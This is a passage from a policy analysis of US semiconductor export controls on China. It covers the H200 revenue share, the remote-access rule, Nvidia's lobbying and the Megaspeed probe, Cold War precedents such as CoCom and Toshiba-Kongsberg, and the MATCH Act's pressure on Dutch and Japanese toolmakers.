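| All 580,000 at the university's price | $36bn | $9bn |

The second row is the most reasonable ceiling. The US government spends $3.9 billion in about five hours.

The Treasury may have received much less than 25 percent of the sales revenue. Customs charges a tariff on the value of goods as they enter the country, which can be the price Nvidia pays its manufacturers rather than the price the Chinese customer pays Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so an H200 that sells for $27,000 might cost it around $7,000. A 25 percent tariff on that cost would be about $1,700, or 6 percent of the sale price. On $2.4 billion of sales, the tariff would raise about $150 million instead of $600 million.

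The tariff is due when a chip enters the United States, whether or not China later admits it. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong took the required route through the United States, someone has already paid duty on them. Beijing's refusal would then have cost Nvidia and its customers money, but not the Treasury.

Huang told the House committees that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. A 25 percent share of that would bring the US government $25 billion a year, but only if Nvidia sold China its newest chips and Beijing wanted them. Huang said that if Washington asked for the same 25 percent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the company would "of course comply".

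### Renting the chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import H200 chips can rent them in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan. It sends its data there, runs its model on the chips and receives the results, and the chips never enter China. American export law had mostly dealt with where chips go and who receives them, so the legal status of much of this business was unclear. Renting also avoided Beijing's import limits.

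The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around limits on physical shipments. It also contains the unusual admission that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, whereas BIS normally writes its own rules.

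Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule also covers companies with Chinese parents, and companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. About 222 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or just over three of its standard racks, would reach the limit. That is low compared with the tens of thousands of processors that developers use to train leading models, and with the 580,000 H200s that the same government had licensed for sale directly to Chinese companies.

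The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one. If a Chinese company rented 500 H200s at each of two linked sites, each site would provide 7.9 million TPP, but their total of 15.8 million would exceed the limit. If it rented 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites, it would have 7,000 chips and every site would be under the limit. The rule therefore restricts training more than everyday use. Each unconnected site could answer users' questions well on its own, but the ten sites together would be nearly useless for training a large model, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly.

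Operators can't avoid the rule by finding Chinese customers after the chips arrive. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that a change of use can require a licence, even for a company that had no part in the original export. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The firm calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January.

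The rule also requires licences to send advanced processors to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. This requirement applies regardless of whom the data centre serves. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt and only have to report their shipments, so a Japanese company that builds a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence for its processors, while an American competitor there may not.

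None of the five belongs to the group that controls the chip supply, but the limit on serving Chinese customers applies everywhere, including in allied countries. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre near Osaka run by Datasection, a Japanese company. If such a contract exceeds the limit, it now needs a US licence to continue, even though the operator is Japanese and the data centre is in Japan.

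### What the allies could make of it

Washington had asked the Netherlands and Japan to refuse sales, arguing that Chinese chipmaking threatened their shared security. Giving the US Treasury a quarter of an H200's price does not reduce that threat, because the chip can still train the same models. The fee also gives the government a small financial incentive to approve sales. Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about taking a public stake in Nvidia, which would give the government a larger incentive.

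Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the leading Democrat on the House China committee, made the objection in August 2025, telling the Associated Press that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either" (quoted in Cameron).

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, defended the H20 deal in August 2025 by saying it raised no security concerns because the United States would not sell China its most advanced processors. He also called the deal a model that other industries might follow. BIS had restricted the H20 four months earlier, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and this is hard to reconcile with Bessent's claim about security. The same defence is harder to make for the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's computing power.

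Charging companies for permission to sell can also be justified, but only if officials first decide on security grounds to allow a limited number of sales, and the money can't affect that decision. The permission is valuable, so it is reasonable for the public to share in the profit. Governments auction radio frequencies for much the same reason. However, the president said in August 2025 that he had asked for the money in return for approving the sales.

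The administration could offer the allies a stronger argument by distinguishing chips from the machines that make them. A processor sold in 2026 does a limited amount of work and is out of date within a few years, while a lithography scanner can print new chips for decades. A government could therefore, without contradiction, allow sales of old processors to keep Chinese companies using American technology and ask the Netherlands to hold back the scanners that would let those companies do without it. This position is reasonable, though Washington would find it easier to argue if it took no share of the revenue. A Dutch minister could answer that ASML's older scanners also keep Chinese factories dependent on a foreign supplier.

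The fee has had little visible effect on allied controls so far. The EU added immersion scanners to its common list three months after the H20 deal, and Japan's revised controls on processors took effect a month after the H200 rule. When Sjoerdsma and Šefčovič objected to American pressure in November 2026, neither focused on the revenue share, and no Dutch, Japanese or Korean minister seems to have complained about it prominently in public. That isn't strong evidence that their governments don't mind, because all three countries had tariff disputes with Washington to settle and little to gain from embarrassing the president.

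The fee is more likely to matter when Washington asks for something new. The House files show that the buyers Washington approved included Alibaba and Tencent. The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies, and its list is one of three that the House China committee used to count ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted firms. Congress and the administration are separate, and many of the same members also objected to the H200 licences. Even so, a Dutch official told to stop ASML from supplying a listed company can now reply that Washington cleared such a company to buy the H200.

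South Korea has a more direct grievance. SK Hynix and Samsung normally can't sell high-bandwidth memory to Chinese companies, but their memory can reach those companies inside Nvidia's H200. Nvidia then earns most of the profit, and the US Treasury collects the tariff.

An ally that wants to know whether security still decides these cases could ask Washington how many H200 applications it has refused and why, since approvals alone can't show this. If BIS refused buyers with military ties who were willing to pay, the control still works, and the charge is an awkward addition to it. If BIS approved nearly every applicant, allies would have good reason to treat the next American request as a commercial one.

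## Weighing what firms tell governments

Officials who write export controls get much of their information from the firms they regulate. ASML knows how many of its scanners are running in China, and Nvidia knows which Chinese companies have asked for which chips. Tighter rules would cost both firms sales, so officials have to judge how far that interest shapes what the firms tell them.

### Tracing a firm's influence

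US law requires lobbyists to report every quarter which bills and agencies they dealt with and how much money was involved. The reports don't show which side a firm took or how much it spent on each bill. Nvidia's filing for the last quarter of 2025, as quoted by the data service Quiver Quantitative, lists the Chip Security Act, the annual defence bill "including S.A. 3505", and export controls in general. Readers have to look up amendment 3505 to learn what it would do, and they still can't tell from the filing whether Nvidia supported it.

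Governments can better judge a firm's claims to legislators by comparing them with what it tells investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Jensen Huang's figure of $100 billion a year for the remaining Chinese market is an estimate of what China might buy. Nvidia's November forecast, which left out licensed sales to China, covered what it expected to sell, so the company could honestly give both figures. A minister who wants to know the immediate cost of a new restriction needs the forecast.

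Diaries and visitor records show who met whom, but rarely what they discussed. A reader can compare drafts of a bill to see exactly what changed, but can't tell from them who asked for it. Between the first text of the MATCH Act and the April substitute, for example, the bill lost its policy of denying servicing licences. That helped ASML, but the Dutch government, Tokyo Electron and anyone worried about memory prices wanted much the same thing. Congress doesn't have to release the wording that firms suggest to its staff. Comments to BIS on a published rule are normally public, so those on the November rule about remote access should show what each firm wants changed.

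### What Nvidia spent

| Year | Nvidia's reported US federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about $0.35–0.6m |
| 2024 | $0.64m |
| 2025 | about $4.9–5.0m |
| 2026 | $1.25m in the second quarter |

The 2024 figure comes from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, an American group that campaigns for political reform. It is consistent with Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, which reports that Nvidia paid two lobbying firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024. At that rate, the payments would come to $640,000 over four quarters.

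The figure for 2023 is less certain. Issue One puts Nvidia's total from December 2022 to the end of 2025 at $6.19 million, which leaves about $0.6 million for December 2022 and all of 2023. The tracking service Legis1 lists the earlier level as $350,000 a year but doesn't specify which year.

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose almost eightfold in 2025, when the company began reporting lobbying by its own staff. Quarterly spending peaked at $1.9 million in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Nvidia spent less than the AI developer Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, and about a fifth as much as Meta. If Nvidia kept up that rate all year, its 2026 total would again be about $5 million.

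Counts of the same lobbying can differ. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts lobbying spending by Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. The higher count probably includes separate filings by outside lobbying firms. A company's own report should already cover what it pays those firms, so adding the two can count the same money twice.

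In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported a much larger figure, nearly $10.5 million, for an effort to preserve the industry's sales to China. It reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run the effort, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) compared that total with the disclosures and could not trace $3.7 million of it. The filings therefore support about $6.8 million at most, and they don't separate China from other subjects.

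Even $10.5 million is tiny compared with the sales at stake. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in one quarter of 2026, almost 500 times its 2025 lobbying budget. Access probably matters more than spending. CBS News' sources say Teter spoke several times a day to officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Huang bargained with the president in person.

The firms' positions are easier to compare than their lobbying budgets. ASML's American filings can't be fairly compared with Nvidia's, because ASML does much of its lobbying in The Hague and Brussels. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA file in the United States, as Nvidia does, but they also lobby through trade associations, whose totals cover much more than China. For example, Legis1 reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied on research funding and supply chain security in 2025. The shareholder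 group ICCR complains that Nvidia names four associations it supports but does not disclose how much of its money they spend on lobbying.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 shows how much an outsider can learn from these records. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, sponsored the bill. It would have made Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

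The act's effect would have depended on how scarce the chips were. Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 of a certain processor. If American customers want 120,000, none can go to China, but if they want only 70,000, the other 30,000 can. The act would therefore have worked much like a ban during a shortage, but it would have had little effect on the H20, which few Americans wanted.

Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill, as Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports. So did Anthropic, which rents large numbers of AI chips. They could argue that the bill would help the United States stay ahead in AI, and it would also have given them priority over Chinese buyers for chips.

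Nvidia argued that the GAIN AI Act would stifle competition, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. The company also said it did not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones. If that was true, the act should have added little more than paperwork, so its strong opposition needs explaining. Nvidia may have worried that American customers could delay sales to China by ordering chips they didn't urgently need, or it may have expected real shortages.

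The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the House did not, so the leaders of both chambers had to negotiate over it. Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC* cites a report that the White House urged Congress in November to oppose the act. The negotiators left it out on 3 December. Huang met President Trump and members of Congress the same day, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*.

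That meeting is weak evidence that Huang changed the outcome, because the White House had already taken Nvidia's side. He may have persuaded the president earlier, or the president may have had his own reasons. The decision came in negotiations, so no member had to cast a recorded vote against the act.

Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The January licensing rule requires that exports not delay American orders, which is close to what the act would have required. Nvidia therefore kept the requirement out of statute but had to accept a similar one as a condition of its licences. BIS can change that condition without Congress, which it could not have done with the act.

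At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars" and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill, but now claimed to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment, Faisal reports. In that answer, he neither confirmed nor disputed the amount.

Nvidia reported spending $5 million on all its federal lobbying in 2025. It spent about $1.6 million of that in the first half of the year, before the fight over the act, and the remaining $3.4 million also covered other bills, export rules and energy. Banks was right about the scale of Nvidia's lobbying in 2025, but the company's filings don't show that it spent $5 million against the act alone.

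By then Banks had a stricter bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Faisal reports that congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the 2026 defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

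### What each firm wants

| | What it wants | The public argument | The commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Access to China | Sales keep Chinese developers on American technology | A market it values at $100bn a year |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Chips for American buyers first | American leadership in AI | Quicker supply |
| US toolmakers | The same limits for Dutch and Japanese rivals | A level playing field | Fewer orders lost to those rivals |
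| ASML | Continued sales and servicing of DUV machines | Limits speed up Chinese substitutes | About 20 percent of its 2026 sales |

American toolmakers support the tighter allied controls in the MATCH Act, but they care more about facing the same rules as their foreign competitors than about how strict those rules are. If Washington relaxed its rules to match Japan's, Lam Research would regain its Chinese customers and have no further complaint about Tokyo Electron. A government that counts on Lam to support strict controls could lose that support as soon as the allies adopt equally strict ones.

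These differences also limit what trade associations can ask for. SEMI, the toolmakers' association, includes ASML and Tokyo Electron as well as their American rivals, so it can't easily ask Washington to restrict one group to benefit the other. It can more easily ask for rules that all governments agree on. That position suits every member, partly because such agreements take years to reach, which delays new restrictions.

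### Does refusing to sell build China's industry?

Nvidia and ASML both argue that selling to China keeps it dependent, while refusing to sell pushes it to build its own industry. ASML's finance chief repeated this argument in October 2026, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The claim could be true and still not justify selling. Suppose Chinese engineers would need ten years to develop a substitute for a foreign tool if China could still buy it, and seven years if it couldn't.

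| Policy | China can buy the tool | China has no new supply | Substitute ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse now | Never | Years 0 to 7 | Year 7 |
| Sell for five years, then refuse | Years 0 to 5 | Years 5 to 8.5 | Year 8.5 |
| Always sell | Always | Never | Year 10 |

In the middle row, half the work remains after five years, and refusal then cuts the time for that half from five years to three and a half. Refusing now brings the substitute forward by three years, as the firms warn, but it also leaves China without new supply for seven years. Always selling delays Chinese independence but never cuts off China's supply.

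Foreign dependence on its chips helps a government only if it might one day cut off the supply or use the threat of a cutoff to win something. The firms that recommend dependence also oppose nearly every cutoff, and they rarely say when one would be justified. A minister should ask them when it would be, because without an answer their argument only supports selling chips.

The evidence from before the controls favours the critics. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and a year later its "Made in China 2025" plan set ambitious targets for domestic production. Washington had no broad controls on Chinese chipmaking at the time. The controls may still have increased China's effort. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, months after Washington restricted Huawei, and a third fund of 344 billion yuan came in 2024. But China's economy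 roughly doubled between 2014 and 2024, so the third fund was only slightly larger than the first as a share of the economy. These funds are also just one part of Chinese state support.

The firms have a better argument about customers. A Chinese factory that could freely buy from Lam or Tokyo Electron had little reason to risk its output on an unproven Chinese tool. Restrictions gave it a reason, and a customer who reports faults every week gives a toolmaker feedback that subsidies can't easily replace. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market more than doubled between 2020 and 2023. Some of that growth must have come from new factories for older chips, where Chinese tools were already adequate, but it still fits what ASML and Nvidia predict.

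China bought foreign chipmaking tools in enormous quantities while it could, and its own toolmakers grew at the same time, so these sales did not stop China from developing substitutes. But when Washington allowed AI chip sales, Beijing still held back from buying, as it did with most of the licensed H200s.

Nvidia can answer that Washington caused Beijing's caution. BIS restricted the H20 without warning in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, and a buyer treated like that will look for another supplier. This explains well why China came to distrust American chips, but it weakens the case for selling them now. If Beijing expects another cutoff whatever Washington promises, permission to sell won't restore China's old dependence on American chips.

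China's progress varies greatly by product, and not in the order the firms' claim would predict. China has been denied EUV machines the longest, since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype that produced the right light but had not yet made working chips. Reuters gave 2028 as the official target for working chips and 2030 as more realistic, which would be nine to eleven years after the denial. China could buy immersion DUV machines largely without restriction until 2023, and it still had no production-ready machine of its own in 2026. The difficulty of building a machine seems to affect China's progress more than whether China can buy it.

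YMTC is a better example for the firms' argument, because it came to lead the Chinese NAND market after Washington put it on the Entity List. But Japan had not barred sales to YMTC by name, so its growth may have resulted as much from incomplete controls as from being refused sales.

The firms' claim therefore deserves the most weight where a working Chinese product is close behind, as with many etching tools, and the least where there is none, as with EUV machines. AI processors are in between, because Huawei makes usable chips but can't make enough of them. A minister could ask any firm that makes the claim which Chinese product would replace its own, when, and in what quantity. ASML's service engineers and Nvidia's sales staff are well placed to answer, and the minister can check their answers a few years later.

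### Megaspeed and Nvidia's leadership

Nvidia's statements about export controls became less credible in late 2026 because investigators were examining whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer, had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

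A week earlier, the New York Times had reported a less flattering version, in which the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened (relayed by Stanciuc, 2026, in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department. Both accounts could be true. The joint statement doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't mention the lawyer and it praises Lutnick, whose department's conduct was in question. The dates of the lawyer's contacts and of the Justice Department's request might settle it.

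No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November. Huang denies wrongdoing, and said in prepared testimony, described in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, that Nvidia did not knowingly sell advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so investigators will also want to know what warnings Nvidia had before May 2025.

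Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. The company had formed a committee of independent directors to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. On 18 November Harvey Jones, the new chair, ruled out Huang's return, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*. Five days later the board unanimously reinstated Huang.

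Nvidia said that the board was satisfied with Huang's candour and, after hearing from senior US officials, was confident that his return posed no national security risk. The board reached this judgement before the independent directors had finished their investigation. Huang later told senators that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to let the board speak to administration officials (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The administration that reassured the board also licensed Nvidia's exports and took a share of the revenue.

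Nvidia also changed how it oversees exports. A new board committee supervises trade compliance, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to the board's governance committee. Before these changes, Nvidia's general counsel ran its legal affairs and helped direct its lobbying on China. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

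House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. He told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with export controls. The committee's leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused him of lying to the public and investors about sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said national security had been "jeopardized" and told Nvidia to preserve its records. These were accusations, and the committee had made no findings. It authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

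Stanciuc writes that the MATCH Act gained support in Washington after the reports about Huang, although it would mainly affect ASML and Tokyo Electron, which had no part in the Megaspeed case.

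## Bringing reluctant allies into line

The MATCH Act would force allies to adopt controls on chipmaking tools that they have so far declined. Washington has several milder ways of getting them to cooperate, and some have worked.

| Means, from mildest to most forceful | Example | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared intelligence and persuasion | EUV machines, 2019 | The ally makes the decision its own |
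| Exemptions for those who match | The 33 countries exempted in December 2024 | It costs Washington little |
| Joint investment | Pax Silica, since 2025 | It can make up for lost sales |
| Threat of extraterritorial control | July 2024 | It is quick, and free if it works |
| Extraterritorial control in use | The fallback in the MATCH Act | It doesn't need the ally's consent |

An extraterritorial control is one that a state applies to sales made by firms in another country.

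The earlier example of two toolmakers helps to compare payments with threats. Once the American firm has stopped selling, Japan gets about $2.35 billion a year by selling and $2 billion by stopping. A joint investment worth $0.35 billion a year to Japan would make up the difference. The United States would gain overall, because it gets security benefits worth $1.75 billion a year if Japan stops selling.

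A threat's effect depends on whether the ally believes it. If Washington is certain to block the Japanese sales, Japan loses the business whatever it does, so it might as well stop the sales under its own law and keep control of its licensing. If Japan puts the chance at one in two, it should stop the sales only if keeping that control is worth at least $0.35 billion a year. At a chance of nine in ten, that threshold falls to about $0.04 billion. Congress can make a threat more believable by writing it into law, because a president can't then quietly drop it.

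### CoCom and its veto

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on trade with communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It met in Paris, had 17 members by the end and was not based on a treaty. The members agreed on common lists of controlled goods, and each enforced them under its own law.

CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so Washington couldn't add an item to the control list without every other member's consent. But a member that wanted to sell a listed item usually had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them, including Washington, could refuse. Governments could approve sales of less sensitive items on their own.

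Exceptions made a long control list tolerable because each government could hope for some leeway for its own firms, but they also undermined the list. In the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, which made it awkward for Washington to urge restraint.

Members could also stop applying a rule. CoCom's controls on China were stricter than those on the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain announced it would treat the two alike. Most of the other members soon did the same. The United States objected and kept its own embargo on China, but did not punish the allies.

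### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules became public in 1987. A few years earlier Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, had shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, had supplied the controllers. The machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. CoCom's list covered them, so the exporters told Japanese officials that they were shipping a simpler model.

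An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Japan's trade ministry looked into it and found nothing wrong. It reopened the case only after the Americans produced more evidence, and Norwegian police began their own investigation.

Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's and Kongsberg's products for at least two years. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more licensing staff. Norway passed a new export control law before the end of the year. American companies that bought parts from Toshiba then lobbied against a general ban, and in 1988 Congress passed a much milder law that barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and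 kept the parent companies out of most US government contracts.

American anger got results within months, but the case was an easy one. Japan and Norway had already accepted the rule against selling the milling machines to the Soviet Union, and the exporters had lied to get around it, so no minister had to defend the sale. ASML's sales to China, by contrast, are legal, and Dutch ministers defend them. The damage from the milling machines was also less clear than Congress assumed, because Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived.

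### When allies cooperate

*Economic Containment* (1992), Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, gives American threats limited credit for allied cooperation. In 1951 Congress passed a law to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents kept waiving the penalty. In Mastanduno's account, the allies cooperated fairly well on goods with a clear military use but soon lost interest in the broader American aim of weakening the Soviet economy. He also argues that the United States led best when it followed its own rules and asked for few exceptions.

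The political scientist Lisa Martin studied about a hundred cases of economic sanctions in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992). She found that other countries joined more readily when the leading state bore high costs itself and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. Both make it more believable that the leading state will see the policy through. Martin also points out that a state that will restrict its trade whatever others do can't bargain over those restrictions, so it has to use threats or rewards on some other issue. The United States has been in this position since October 2022.

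The nearest Cold War precedent for the MATCH Act is the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, which Martin examines at length. In June that year, the Reagan administration extended its ban on pipeline equipment to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that used American technology under licence. The British, French, Italian and West German governments backed their firms, and the French government ordered an American-owned factory in France to deliver. Washington penalised several of the firms, then lifted the ban in November. Throughout the dispute, Europeans pointed out that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. A Dutch minister could make a similar objection today, because the United States allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China.

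Allies have more trade to lose now than they did in CoCom's time. The Soviet bloc was a minor customer for most Western manufacturers, while China provided 39 percent of the five big toolmakers' revenue in 2024. Western Europe also had the Soviet army next door, and few Dutch voters fear China in that way. Unlike CoCom, today's coalition has no committee in which one government can block another's sale. But Washington has a much stronger legal hold over foreign goods than it had in 1950, because almost every chipmaking machine contains chips that bring it under American law. The Cold War record is therefore a better guide to how allies react to pressure than to how much pressure Washington can apply.

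### The EUV licence of 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, widely reported to be SMIC. The licence expired in mid-2019 before ASML had shipped the machine, and the government never renewed it. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had repeatedly raised the sale with the Dutch. When the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House in July 2019, a US official gave his team an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology, according to the Reuters report. Soon after the visit, the government decided not to renew the licence.

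The Americans had also looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They found that American parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value, which was below the general threshold for US law to apply. They relied on persuasion mostly because they had no good alternative.

Even so, ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, as Stanciuc notes, and the policy has survived three changes of Dutch government. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China, which ASML denied, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). If he was right, someone got around the policy, but the Dutch government hadn't abandoned it.

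Quiet diplomacy also suited the Dutch government, which let a licence lapse without having to announce a ban or name China. ASML lost little, because it could sell every EUV machine it made to other customers and had no competitor that could take the Chinese order. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, so the government needed no new law. Persuasion alone achieved less with immersion DUV machines, which had few competitors but none of the other advantages.

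### The threat of July 2024

By 2024 the Biden administration wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict older tools and the servicing of machines already in China. In July Bloomberg reported that American officials had told both governments the United States might use the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept supplying advanced technology to China. ASML's shares fell about 11 percent that day.

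Seven weeks later the Dutch government announced that it would require export licenses for the class of immersion machines that includes the NXT:1980i. In December Washington published its new rules, which exempted both countries. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced further controls, which took effect that April.

The dates suggest that the threat worked, but the Dutch government was also under pressure because Washington already required licences to sell the NXT:1980i to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government regained the power to decide on those licences by adopting its own control. An ally would do this if it expected to lose the sales anyway and wanted to keep control of its licensing.

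The United States got less from the threat on its other demands. Neither country adopted a list of banned Chinese chip firms, and ASML's engineers kept working in Chinese factories. Changes to a list of controlled goods are easy to see and compare, so an ally can make them to satisfy the United States and still grant licenses as it did before. The House committee's figures for 2024 end too early to show whether that happened.

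### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a grouping of countries that supply minerals, chips, energy and computing for AI. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign, and Taiwan took part as a guest. In the non-binding declaration, signatories say they will invest together, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology. Pax Silica has no common list of controlled goods, and its members cannot veto each other's exports.

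In June 2026 the Netherlands joined a US-led chip pact, presumably Pax Silica, and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act. The two moves are compatible, because joining required little of the Netherlands and let Sjoerdsma argue that his country was already a willing partner. It also gives Dutch officials another regular channel to Washington.

A grouping like Pax Silica is useful to the Americans mainly if it brings allies money or orders. By the earlier estimate, ASML would lose about €1.5 billion of gross profit a year if it lost the whole Chinese market but could resell four-fifths of the machines elsewhere. New factories in allied countries would create some of that demand. But companies would have built many of them anyway because of the AI boom, and they help ASML whether or not the Netherlands restricts exports. An investment influences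 an ally's decision on export controls only if Washington makes it conditional on that decision, and so far nothing public ties Pax Silica membership to export controls.

### The tools and factories in the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act's Senate sponsors say the bill aims to stop adversaries from buying chokepoint tools that they "cannot build themselves" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, supports it as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls (*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026).

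The bill would control key tools going anywhere in China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. It would also control nearly everything going to certain factories, including tools that no ally controls today. Under this second rule, a Chinese-owned factory making advanced chips couldn't buy even an old dry scanner from ASML or a coating tool from Tokyo Electron.

The first version, which the U.S. House of Representatives received on 2 April 2026, defined key tools broadly. It named all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", along with very low-temperature etching equipment, cobalt deposition equipment and the tools that make vertical connections for stacked memory. It also covered anything that already needed a licence for export to China.

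The substitute that the U.S. House of Representatives considered later in April replaced most of these names with references to entries on the American control list, which still cover many of the same tools. Immersion machines remain covered regardless of their overlay, because the text cites their entry but omits its overlay condition. The text covers other tools only where an existing licence requirement carries a presumption of denial.

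Both House texts also let officials add a tool to the list if no Chinese firm makes large numbers of a version with abilities comparable to the market leader's. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, a Chinese tool is "comparable" only if advanced chipmakers outside China would prefer it to the leading tool or be indifferent between the two. Probably no Chinese lithography machine would pass this demanding test, but some etching tools might. If Samsung bought AMEC's etchers in quantity because they were good enough, those purchases would help take such tools off the list.

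The substitute also narrowed the list of factories by removing a clause in the first text that covered any plant owned by a company with a joint research or technology agreement with Huawei, SMIC or a Chinese toolmaker. The clause did not require the plant to be in China, so, read literally, it could have reached a European factory whose owner had one research contract with Huawei.

### How the 150 days would work

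The countdown to the deadline starts when the bill becomes law, but allies can't match the American rules until they know which tools and factories to cover.

| Days after enactment | First House text | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with allies begin | 0 | 0 |
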